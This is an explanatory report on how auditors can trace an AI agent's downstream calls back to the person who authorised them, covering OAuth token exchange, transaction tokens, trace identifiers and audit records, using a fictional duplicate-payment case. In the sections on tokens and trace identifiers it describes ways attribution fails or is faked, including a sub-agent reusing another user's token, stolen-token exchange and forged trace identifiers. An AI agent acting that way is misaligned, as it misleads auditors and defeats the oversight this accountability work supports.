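# Tracing downstream calls back to the person who authorised an AI agent: method, evidence and limits

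## What the test asks, and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and other software to carry it out. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision" to achieve complex goals. A company might use one to process expenses or repair code. To do this, the agent has to send requests to other systems, such as a request to read a file from cloud storage, change a row in a database, or use another firm's API (application programming interface, the entry point for requests from other programs). Each of these requests is a downstream call.

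Tracing a downstream call means working backwards from its record, through credentials and logs, to the person the agent made it for. An auditor may need to do this when a payment goes to the wrong place, or when a patient wants to know who looked at a medical file.

A principal is a person, organisation or program that a computer system recognises and grants permissions to. An employee with a login is a principal, and so is a backup program with its own account. A program's account is called a service account, and it is often used for many people's requests because one account per program is easier to manage than one per user.

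A caller usually shows what it is allowed to do by presenting an access token, a short-lived digital credential that can also show whom the caller is acting for. Holding a token is weak proof of identity. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can present it, and that the same is true of API keys, the fixed secret strings that many services accept instead.

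The system that receives the call normally writes a line in an audit log with the time, the account, the action and perhaps the result. The amount of detail depends on whoever set up the logging. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a database log that shows an agent made a call but leaves out the query and the data that came back.

The test is whether the evidence for one recorded call leads to exactly one originating principal, the person or organisation whose request or standing authorisation began the chain that ended in the call. Standing authorisation covers work that nobody starts by hand. If a finance director has told an agent to match invoices every night, the director is the originating principal of each resulting database call. Because the test concerns a single call, a company that can trace nearly all of its calls may still fail on the one in dispute.

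### Ana's duplicate payment

In this fictional case, Ana is a finance analyst at a company where forty people use the same expense agent. She notices that the company has paid a supplier twice for one invoice and asks the agent to correct the error, giving it the invoice number and the number of the second payment.

The expense agent hands the work to a reconciliation sub-agent, a separate agent that specialises in matching payments to invoices. The sub-agent reads the invoice file from cloud storage to check the amount. Then it runs one UPDATE on the payments table in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, to mark the second payment as void. Ana sees a short message that the correction went through.

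Two systems received a call, and each wrote one line:

```
2026-11-12T14:03:07Z  storage      READ invoices/inv-20417.pdf
                      caller=role/recon-agent   result=ok

2026-11-12T14:03:09Z  payments-db  UPDATE payments SET status='void'
                                   WHERE payment_id=88213
                      account=recon_svc         rows=1
```

In the first line, `recon-agent` is a role, which on a cloud platform is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. In the second, `recon_svc` is the sub-agent's service account at the database. An auditor can learn details such as the exact file and the exact change from these lines, but neither line mentions Ana or the expense agent. Only the similar names and the two-second gap connect the lines to each other.

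A company could store ten years of log lines ending in `account=recon_svc` and still be unable to trace a call to Ana from them. Nian and colleagues prove a small theorem about compliance rules, which they say is not deep, that applies here by analogy. If a record's format lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. The link to Ana has to come from the token behind the call, the records of the two agents, or the login with which she opened her session.

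### Four ways a trace can end

The outcome depends on what the auditor finds in those other places. The table uses the UPDATE from Ana's case and adds Ben, a colleague who uses the same expense agent.

| Outcome | Where the evidence leads | How the trace of the UPDATE could end this way |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | To exactly one originating principal | The database also logged a run number. That number matches one run of the expense agent, which began with a request from Ana's login. |
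| Ambiguous | To more than one possible originating principal | Ben asked for a correction in the same minute. Both jobs went through `recon_svc`, and the surviving records fit either of them. |
| Broken | To an agent, a service account or a missing record, and no further | The trail reaches the sub-agent and stops, because nobody kept a record of the hand-over from the expense agent. |
| Misattributed | To one principal, but the wrong one | The sub-agent reused a token left over from Ben's earlier job, so the records show Ben. |

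Ambiguous and broken traces differ in where the candidate names come from. In the ambiguous case, Ana and Ben are candidates because records from that particular minute point to each of them, and one more detail, such as the payment number in Ben's request, might show which of them authorised the call. If only forty people can use the expense agent, a trace that stops at the sub-agent also leaves a limited set of candidates, but it is broken because those forty names come from a list of users rather than from records of this call.

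Nian and colleagues give an example of a broken trace with more links. Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, and B runs a third-party add-on that calls an outside API and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call to the API, but not that A started the task or that the system picked the add-on while the task was running. The auditor can see which agent made the API call but cannot trace it back to the person at the start of the chain.

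A misattributed trace does the most damage, since it ends in a single name and so looks like a resolved one. The auditor cannot tell the two apart by reading the same records more carefully, and needs an independent fact. For example, the auditor may know that Ben was on leave that day, or may have planted a test request and know in advance whose name should come out. Without such a check, a count of resolved traces will include an unknown number of misattributed ones.

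### Who sent it, for whom, and who is to blame

In Ana's case these questions have separate answers, though people who read logs often treat them as one. The reconciliation sub-agent sent the UPDATE for Ana. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether something went wrong and, if so, what.

From the two bare log lines, a reader can nearly tell who sent the calls, but not which person authorised them. The reverse would happen if the agent had logged in to the database as Ana, which is impersonation (under delegation, the record would show both Ana and the agent). The OpenID Foundation (2026), the industry body behind a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that an agent with a person's credentials becomes indistinguishable from that person in every audit log. Tracing such a call leads to Ana's name in one step, and the name is right if she made the request, but nobody could tell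 from the log whether an agent ran the UPDATE or Ana typed it herself. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, giving agents credentials in this way has quickly become common among individuals and inside companies.

Assigning blame requires more evidence than either of the other two. If the UPDATE voided a payment that the company really owed, Ana may have copied the wrong number, or the sub-agent may have misread the invoice, and a correct trace to Ana would look the same in both cases. Nian and colleagues propose a framework in which a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and how far the auditor can trust the record. The originating principal's name is only part of the answer about responsibility, because the chain they want to recover runs from the user through the agent and its tools to the final service, and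 the fault may lie anywhere along it.

### Why NIST is asking now

Service accounts hid people's names long before agents existed, and Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that many of the problems they list have troubled identity management for decades. Agents make the problem worse. A conventional payments program makes the same calls each time a user presses the same button, so an auditor can read its code and work out what sort of request led to an UPDATE. An agent chooses its steps while it runs and may pass some of them to other agents, so the auditor can learn little about the request from the code or the account name. Volume also matters, and Booth and colleagues write that the scale and range of such automated actions could grow exponentially.

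Their concept paper came out on 5 February 2026, with comments open until 2 April. Under auditing, it contains the question behind the tracing test almost word for word: how to ensure non-repudiation (proof that holds up against a later denial) for what agents do and "binding back to human authorization". The paper also separates two of the three questions about Ana's UPDATE. One proposed area of work, access delegation, would link specific users to agents, which concerns the person a call is made for. Another, logging and transparency, would link specific actions to the agent that took them, which concerns the sender.

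The scope is narrower than the questions suggest. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside enterprises, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and they leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper requests advice and doesn't offer a procedure for tracing a call. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, spoke of around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. He described opinion as divided between those who want existing standards to evolve and a smaller group that wants something new.

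The work belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes how it built them. Since the comment period closed, the centre has published a summary of the comments and decided to look at consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. In September it outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

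According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. At Ana's company, an administrator may have launched the expense agent in January, ten months before Ana typed her request. A system that traced the agent to that administrator would satisfy the wording, read literally, without tracing the UPDATE to Ana.

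The project is still at an early stage. In mid-November 2026 its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", now on a rolling basis, and NCCoE had yet to publish even a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.) Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. The project is due to end with a practice guide containing worked architectures and build details from the centre's laboratory, but an auditor who has to trace a call like Ana's today must rely on existing standards and whatever records the company has kept.

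## How a credential can name both the person and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without sharing a password. The person approves the access, an authorization server (at Ana's company, the login system) issues an access token, and the application presents that token to the service. This works well when one application calls one service, but Ana's correction passes through two agents before it reaches the payments database. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, argues that plain OAuth leaves a company two poor options in such a case. The agents can reuse Ana's token, which hides their involvement, or use a fixed API key with broad permissions, which hides that they are acting for Ana.

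*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension that offers a way to show both the person and the agent. It lets a program trade a token it has received for a new one suited to the next system it has to call. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the extension as RFC 8693.

### Impersonation and delegation

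RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues, allows both impersonation, where the new token shows only the person, and delegation, where it also shows the agent. The result depends partly on the agent's request, which must include a `subject_token` for the person the work is for and may include an `actor_token` for the program that will use the new token. If the expense agent sends Ana's token as the subject and leaves out the actor field, it is requesting impersonation. If it fills in both fields, the authorization server can put both names in the new token, but whether it does so is up to the server and the company's policy. A company can therefore comply fully with the standard and still issue tokens that show only Ana. An auditor who hears that a system "uses token exchange" needs to see a real token, or the server's configuration, before relying on it.

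### Ana's token, claim by claim

Many of these tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short pieces of structured text with a digital signature. Each named value inside is a claim. Once decoded, the token with which the expense agent calls the reconciliation sub-agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "aud": "recon-agent",
  "scope": "payments.correct",
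  "iat": 1794492178,
  "exp": 1794492478,
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the authorization server that created and signed the token.
- `sub` is the subject, the person the work is for. Here it is Ana.
- `aud` is the audience, the system that should accept the token.
- `scope` lists what the holder may do with it.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. These two values mean 14:02:58 and 14:07:58 on 12 November 2026.
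- `act` is the actor, the party that is using the token on Ana's behalf.

Under impersonation the `act` line would be missing, and everything else could stay the same.

Ten seconds later the sub-agent has to change the payments table. Suppose for now that the payments database accepts tokens of this kind directly. The sub-agent trades the token above for a new one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
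  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "aud": "payments-db",
  "scope": "payments.void",
  "iat": 1794492188,
  "exp": 1794492248,
  "act": {
    "sub": "recon-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
  }
}
```

Ana is still the subject. The outer `act` holds the current actor, now the reconciliation sub-agent, and the expense agent has moved one level down. Deeper entries represent earlier actors, so an auditor can trace the chain from Ana to the expense agent, then to the sub-agent, and finally to the database.

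RFC 8693 restricts an `act` entry to details that identify the actor, so an expiry time or an audience has no meaning there. The nested entry shows that the expense agent took part, but not when it handed over the work or what it was allowed to do at that stage. The token also doesn't show which payment Ana asked about, since `payments.void` would cover any payment in the table. The number of layers isn't a reliable count of the agents, because an agent that exchanges a token twice can appear twice, and the standard has no rule for merging the duplicates.

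A system that receives the token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and Jones and colleagues call any prior actors "informational only". When deciding whether to allow the UPDATE, the database can therefore consider Ana and the sub-agent but must ignore the expense agent. An error in the sub-agent's entry might well make the database refuse the call, and somebody would notice, but the call would go through even if the expense agent's entry were wrong or missing. The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so the expense agent's entry is still evidence of what the issuer recorded, but an auditor should confirm it from the issuer's log or the expense agent's own records.

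Another problem is that two issuers may treat the nesting differently. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain from one exchange to the next. They propose six profiles, which range from disclosing the whole chain to disclosing only the actor. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) similarly finds no consistent way to use `act` across token types. According to *AI Identity*, both NIST's project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

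### How the exchange works, and where Ana can drop out

The two tokens come about in five steps:

1. Ana logs in, and the authorization server issues a token with her name in `sub`. The expense agent receives this token along with her request.
2. The expense agent sends the server Ana's token as the subject and its own token as the actor, and gives the sub-agent as the intended recipient.
3. The server validates both tokens and issues the shorter token shown above.
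4. The sub-agent receives that token with the job. It sends the token back to the server as the subject, adds its own token as the actor, and gives the payments database as the recipient.
5. The server issues the nested token, and the sub-agent presents it with the UPDATE.

Neither agent writes Ana's name into a token, and neither can change the name afterwards without invalidating the signature. But the agents choose which token to submit, and the server's checks don't cover that choice well.

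RFC 8693 requires the server to validate the subject token and any actor token, but the criteria depend on the type of token. For a JWT, this normally means checking the signature and the expiry time. The company decides whether the program making the request must also prove its own identity. Jones and colleagues warn that without such proof, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for further tokens. The company can also add an optional claim, `may_act`, to Ana's token to specify who may act for her, so that the server can reject requests from other programs. The server still can't confirm that Ana asked for this particular correction, because it receives a valid token with her name but not what she typed.

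The trace breaks if the sub-agent skips the exchange and gets a token on its own behalf, which OAuth allows programs to do. The `sub` field would then contain the sub-agent's name, and Ana's would appear nowhere. If the expense agent instead omits the actor token, the new token will identify Ana but not the agent.

The most troublesome case arises when the sub-agent submits a token left over from Ben's job. The token is genuine, so until it expires the server will accept it and sign a new token with Ben as the subject. Exchanging a token does not normally invalidate it, so the sub-agent can reuse it repeatedly unless the company adds a one-time rule. Checking `may_act` would not help, because the sub-agent is allowed to work for Ben too. An auditor would find a correctly signed token that attributes the call to the wrong person.

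To discover such a swap, the auditor has to see the token the sub-agent handed in. The new token won't show it, since Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The server's log of exchanges can provide the link if the company keeps one, but the standard doesn't require it to.

### One token for the whole journey

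When tokens are exchanged at every step, any program could drop Ana's identity. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes issuing one short-lived token at the entrance to a company's systems and passing it along unchanged. At Ana's company, a gateway would exchange her access token for a transaction token when her request arrives. The expense agent, the sub-agent and the database would then all receive the same token, and each would check it before acting.

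A transaction token must contain `sub` for the person or program behind the transaction, `txn` for a unique transaction number, and `req_wl` for the program that requested the token. It can also carry details that stay fixed along the whole chain, such as the action and its parameters. In Ana's case these might be "void" and payment 88213, which an auditor could compare with the UPDATE. That would be much better evidence than the scope `payments.void`. But the gateway needs these details at the start. This is easy when a customer fills in a form to buy shares, as in the draft's example, and harder when an agent works out its steps along the way.

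The draft doesn't define a use for `act`. In Ana's token, `req_wl` would identify the gateway, not the sub-agent that changed the table. The database would get the sub-agent's identity from a separate login, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid programs from using a transaction token to prove who they are. The log therefore has to combine Ana's name from the token with the sub-agent's name from the login.

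Ana's name is well protected once the token exists. The issuer can replace a token partway through, for instance to narrow what it permits, but the replacement must keep the same subject and transaction number. The weak point is how the name first gets into the token. If the requesting program has no token from the person, the draft lets it submit a statement naming the person that it signed itself, or even an unsigned one. The issuer must authenticate the program and decide whether it may make such requests, but it may have no evidence for the name beyond the program's statement. A token that began with Ana's login and one that began with an unsigned statement about her can look the same to an auditor, who needs the issuer's records to tell them apart.

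Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds the missing agent. In this version, `act` holds the agent that obtained the original access token, and both `act` and the person in `sub` stay fixed. Another claim, updated at each hand-over between agents, records the originating agent, the current agent and the number of hops. But when an agent starts work on its own schedule, `sub` is typically the agent itself and `act` is absent. The finance director who ordered the nightly invoice matching would not appear in the token, so the auditor would have to trace the director by finding out who set up the schedule.

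### Crossing into another organisation

A transaction token is valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls. If the sub-agent had to ask an outside payment company to reverse the duplicate payment, it would need a token from that company's authorization server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get one. The sub-agent asks its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the payment company's server, then presents the grant there. The payment company's server validates the grant and issues an access token, but it must refuse if it cannot identify the subject.

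Ana's name may change on the way, because either server can add, alter or remove claims. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a user who is `johndoe@a.example` on one side and `doe.john@b.example` on the other. A server may also change a token for privacy, since the payment company may not need some of the details. The company's log could then identify Ana only as `customer-4471`. To trace that entry back to her, an auditor needs the mapping from whichever server made the change, as it stood on the day of the call. The sub-agent's name could disappear at the same point, because the draft makes it optional to pass on the identities of earlier systems in the chain and does not define how to represent altered claims.

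This proposal is close to becoming a standard, and companies can already use it. The IETF lists many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server.

### Designs made for agents

In the designs so far, an auditor has to trust an issuer's statement that Ana authorised the work. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes that Ana sign the authorisation herself. The design uses three tokens: an ordinary login token for Ana, a token that describes the agent, and a delegation token in which Ana authorises that agent to act for her. The delegation token contains the limits of the agent's authority and conditions such as an expiry time, and can include a summary of the agent's goal. Before granting access, a service checks that the delegation token refers to valid tokens for both Ana and the agent. Ana's signature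 is more direct evidence than a record from the login system, provided that only she controls the signing key. If the company's software signs for her whenever she clicks a button, the auditor still has to trust the software.

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) mostly addresses a different problem, which is detecting changes to an agent. It gives each agent an identity based on a checksum, a short code computed from the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, so editing the prompt changes the code. Software inside the agent's process computes the code, and the issuer compares it with the registered value before issuing an "intent token" for one step of a workflow. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every attack request in tests. The checksum could help an auditor establish which version of an agent made a call, which matters if someone has since changed the prompt.

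It does less to identify the person. In the paper's example token, `sub` is a vulnerability-scanning application, the delegation chain starts with an orchestrating agent, and no person appears. The later specification, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), puts the agent's identifier in `sub`, and a token request has no field for the person's name. An auditor who treated the start of such a chain as the originating principal would be naming a program. To identify Ana, the auditor would need another record connecting the run to her request.

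Most of these designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. Anyone can submit one, and an individual draft has no endorsement from the IETF. A working-group draft has the support of a standards group but can still change.

| Design | Who appears in the token | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | The person; also the agent, if the issuer adds it | Published standard since January 2020 |
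| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | The person, perhaps under another identifier; earlier systems optional | Version 17 of 19 July; in the queue for final editing as a Proposed Standard |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | The person and the program that requested the token | Working-group draft, version 11 of 30 July; the group has reached consensus and the write-up is pending |
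| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | The person and the agent, or the agent alone if it works on its own schedule | Individual draft of 22 May; expiry date 23 November |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | The person and as much of the chain as the profile discloses | Individual draft of 15 June; expires 17 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | The person and the actor, in a consistent form across token types | Individual draft of 30 April; expiry date 1 November |
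| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | The person, who also signs, and the agent | Research paper of January 2025 |
| Agentic JWT (Goswami) | The agent and the chain of agents | Individual draft, version 01 of 27 June; expires 29 December |

### What an auditor checks

Suppose the auditor has the nested token from Ana's case and the log line for the UPDATE. A valid signature shows that the issuer created the token and that nobody has altered it since. To check the signature, the auditor needs the public key that the issuer was using on 12 November. Issuers replace their keys from time to time, so the company has to keep the old public keys.

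The auditor often won't have the complete token, because anyone who can read a log could copy a live token from it and use it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore forbid logging complete transaction tokens, and allow either the claims with the signature removed or a hash, a short fingerprint of the token. With only the claims, the auditor cannot repeat the signature check and has to trust that the database did so at the time. A hash contains no names, but the auditor can match it to the issuer's record of issued tokens and read the names there. Keeping both adds little overhead and covers more cases.

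The issuer in `iss` should be the server that the database was configured to trust on the day of the call, because a company's test server may also produce valid signatures, for accounts that anyone can create. If the call crossed into another organisation, there are two issuers to check.

The audience has to be `payments-db`. The shorter token shown earlier has `recon-agent` as its audience, so it is evidence that Ana's job reached the sub-agent, but it cannot show that a particular database call was part of that job.

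The token must also have been valid when the call took place. The UPDATE ran at 14:03:09, and the token was valid from 14:03:08 to 14:04:08. It doesn't matter that the token had expired by the time of the audit. With a token that lasts one minute, though, a clock that is a few seconds off can make a valid token look expired or not yet valid. The validity period also doesn't prove that Ana's access was still in force, because under RFC 8693 cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens issued from it.

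A token can pass all of these checks and still not belong to this call. The sub-agent may have made twenty changes in that minute, some of them for Ben. What connects the token to the UPDATE is the log of the system that received both, and the useful version of the line would look something like this:

```
2026-11-12T14:03:09Z  payments-db  UPDATE payments SET status='void'
                                   WHERE payment_id=88213
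                      sub=ana@corp.example   act=recon-agent
                      prior=expense-agent    rows=1
```

Ana's company has only the line ending in `account=recon_svc`, and that line would be the same whether the sub-agent had presented a perfect token or none. If the database had logged `sub` but not `act`, the change would look like Ana's own work.

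## Joining records from different systems into one chain

When a database logs `sub=ana@corp.example` beside the UPDATE, that entry gives the auditor most of what they need to link the call to a person. More often, one system records the person's name and another records the call. In Ana's case, the auditor would need the expense application's record of her login and message, each agent's record of what it did, and the log lines from storage and the payments database. Different teams may run these systems, with different clocks and formats.

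Monitoring tools are divided in a similar way. *AgentSight* (2025) describes one group, including LangSmith and Datadog, that follows the steps inside an agent application but misses what happens outside it. Another group, including Falco and Tracee, tracks what programs do to the operating system but has no information about the task. The sub-agent's own record might contain the step "void payment 88213", and the database might show an UPDATE on the same payment. These are probably the same event, but if the sub-agent tried twice, or Ben asked for the same correction, the payment number won't identify which call made the update. The auditor needs a value unique to this call that both systems recorded.

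### The attribution gap

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can connect to a task a human authorised. It describes such a call as more dangerous than one without credentials, because it passes every check and looks legitimate.

They give three causes:

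- **Correlation.** Several agents run at once, in different security zones and with different log formats, which makes it hard to match their events.
- **Lost context.** The person's task and its limits have to reach the final call, but an agent along the way may discard or summarise them. The expense agent might pass on "void payment 88213" and leave out who asked.
- **Time.** All the logs in between must still exist, agree with each other and be searchable when the auditor needs them. If Ana's company keeps database logs for seven years but agent logs for thirty days, an auditor who arrives in February can read the UPDATE and nothing that led to it.

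Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. This inference is too strong, because the other 72% would include a company that can trace every payment but not the calls in its test environment. "Human sponsor" may also mean the person answerable for the agent, who at Ana's company would be an administrator, not Ana.

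### Trace identifiers

Engineers were joining records across systems long before agents existed, mostly to find out why a request was slow or had failed. Their usual method is to give each request a random label and pass it to every system that helps to answer it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that maintains many web standards, defines a common format for this label. It travels in a header, a line of metadata sent with a web request:

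```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e92d45b3f16-a41c09e27d5b8f30-01
```

The `00` is the version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole run. The next 16 identify the operation that made this request, so they change at every step. The final `01` means the caller may have recorded its part.

Each system also needs to store what it did. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting such records, calls one unit of work a span. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, a span has its own identifier, the trace identifier, start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. The spans from Ana's correction might look like this, with the identifiers cut to four characters:

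```
trace  span  parent  recorded by     operation            start
7c1e   3f9a  -       expense-app     receive request      14:02:55
7c1e   c27e  3f9a    expense-agent   plan correction      14:02:56
7c1e   58b1  c27e    recon-agent     match payment        14:02:59
7c1e   e60d  58b1    recon-agent     call storage         14:03:07
7c1e   a41c  58b1    recon-agent     call payments-db     14:03:09
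```

If the payments database wrote the `traceparent` value into its log, the auditor can match the UPDATE to span `a41c`. The parent identifiers then lead to `58b1`, `c27e` and finally `3f9a`, which has no parent and is therefore the start of the run.

W3C defined the `traceparent` format for web requests, so other protocols need their own way to pass the value on. Agents often reach their tools through one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A finalised MCP proposal puts `traceparent` in a metadata field of each message, which lets the same trace continue from an agent to a tool server.

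None of these spans contains Ana's name. W3C forbids personal information in the header, whose only stated purpose is correlation. To link `3f9a` to Ana, the auditor needs a record with both the trace identifier and her login, most likely from the expense application. The sample audit event in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has twelve fields, including the workflow, the span, its parent, the calling agent and the agent called, but none for a person. A company could log every exchange between its agents in this format and still be unable to trace one back to a person, because the chain would end at the first agent.

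One remedy is to send the name with the trace. OpenTelemetry lets an application attach extra values, called baggage, and its *Baggage* page gives a user ID as an example. But each system has to copy the value into its own records explicitly. Baggage also has no built-in check that the value is genuine. Software often adds baggage to outgoing requests automatically, so Ana's ID could end up with an outside company.

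The chain of spans can also have gaps for ordinary reasons:

- A system may start a new trace, for example because the header it received was invalid or because it doesn't want outsiders to correlate its requests.
- Many companies record only a sample of traces to save money. At one in a hundred, which W3C mentions as an example, the spans for a disputed call will probably not exist.
- Work that waits in a queue may run under a new trace. OpenTelemetry provides a "span link" to connect it to the old one, but links are optional.

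Trace identifiers are easy to fake because they are unsigned. W3C warns that a malicious caller could reuse an identifier so that unrelated requests appear under it. An auditor can use trace identifiers to find the relevant records quickly, but should take the name of the person who authorised the agent from the login record or a signed token.

### Audit records with the person's name

An audit needs to show who made a request, although an engineer can find a slow database without knowing. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose adding identity, delegation and the current state of permissions to the trace. Their Internet-Draft, dated 7 September, is an individual submission that expires in March 2027. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's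 agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without joined records, the user cannot find out which of the three agents went wrong.

In their design there is no central observer, and each participant records its own part. The records come in four types:

- An interaction record holds what passed between the person and the agent, such as Ana's message or an approval.
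- A delegation record shows one party giving authority to another, with its scope and limits.
- An action record describes a call to another system.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in permissions, such as an approval that adds write access.

All four share a trace identifier, and each refers to an earlier event. Adapted from the draft's example, an action record for the UPDATE might be:

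```json
{
  "event_id": "act-72",
  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e92d45b3f16",
  "parent_id": "del-31",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:03:09Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "recon-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana@corp.example" },
  "action": { "target": "payments-db", "operation": "void_payment" },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana@corp.example", "expense-agent", "recon-agent"]
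}
```

Here `del-31` is the record of the expense agent handing the job to the sub-agent, and its parent would be `int-08`, the record of Ana's message. The auditor can therefore reach Ana either by reading `on_behalf_of` or by following the parent records back to her message. If the two disagree, something is wrong with the records.

The draft is inconsistent in two places, and Kühlewind and Birkholz describe its field names as placeholders. In one passage the user is the `sub` of every token issued for the run, but in the sample token the `sub` is the agent and the user appears only in the delegation chain. Software that read only `sub` would return the agent's name. The agent writes the action record in one passage, but in another the boundary where the call takes effect writes it. The difference matters because an agent's record of its own call doesn't independently confirm that the call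 happened as described.

If records hold only parent identifiers, one missing record cuts the UPDATE off from Ana. Copying the full chain into every record, as `delegation_chain` does, avoids this. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) similarly requires each entry in a system with many agents to contain the whole chain from the originating principal, including the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool and the authority in force. The aim is to prevent "attribution dilution", where each action is still attributable but its connection to the original person becomes unclear after several hand-overs. This happens, for example, when a coordinating agent reduces a worker's records to "the agent decided X". However, copying the chain also copies its errors. If the expense agent starts the chain with Ben's name by mistake, every later record will repeat the mistake, so comparing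 the records won't reveal it.

Sharing these identifiers more widely lets others learn more about a company's staff. An outside service that sees the same chain identifier in several places can follow Ana's activity across them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or replacing the chain with a meaningless code at the company's boundary. The auditor then needs the decryption key or the table that maps the code back to the chain.

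### Why a trace cannot show which grant applied

Suppose Ana has given the expense agent two jobs, and the records show everything the agent did that afternoon. An auditor may want to know which job led to a particular call. Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that calls with the same trace identifier do not necessarily belong to the same job. One trace can contain work done under several grants of authority. A single grant can also produce several traces, for instance when an agent retries a step or works on parts of the task separately.

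They illustrate this with six events from an agent that holds two grants at once and uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared documents. The table shows three ways to divide the events between grant 1 and grant 2, the first two of which come from Mishra and Sharad.

| Event | Trace | Divided by trace | Divided by service (Drive or not) | Divided by reading or writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
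| 1. Read a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Read Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Read a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Read Confluence | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Post to Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Write a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The division by trace and the division by service are identical, because trace A contains every Drive event and no others. Mishra and Sharad present them as two incompatible explanations of the same log, so the published example fails to show what they intended. The last column repairs the example. Grant 1 might have covered gathering material and grant 2 publishing the result. The log would look exactly the same, but events 2, 4 and 6 would fall under different grants.

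Their general proof doesn't depend on the example:

1. Let *E* be the recorded events, and let *R* be the true assignment of those events to grants. The log contains *E*, the links showing which event caused which, and ordinary attributes such as the account, action and time. By assumption, none of these depends on *R*.
2. Take any log with at least two events, and suppose there were two grants. Choose two different groups of events, *S* and *S′*, each containing at least one event but not all of them.
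3. In one possible history, grant 1 covers *S* and grant 2 covers everything else. In another, grant 1 covers *S′* and grant 2 covers everything else.
4. The two histories have different assignments but produce the same log. No method that uses only the log can tell which one happened.

Six events can be divided between two grants in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each grant covers at least one event. As in the theorem by Nian and colleagues, the problem is a missing field, and adding more spans won't help if none of them identifies the grant.

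### How far the result reaches

The proof does not apply if the log contains something that identifies the grant. This could be a delegation identifier, which is a label the system attaches to every action taken under one grant, or the fingerprint of a token issued for a single job.

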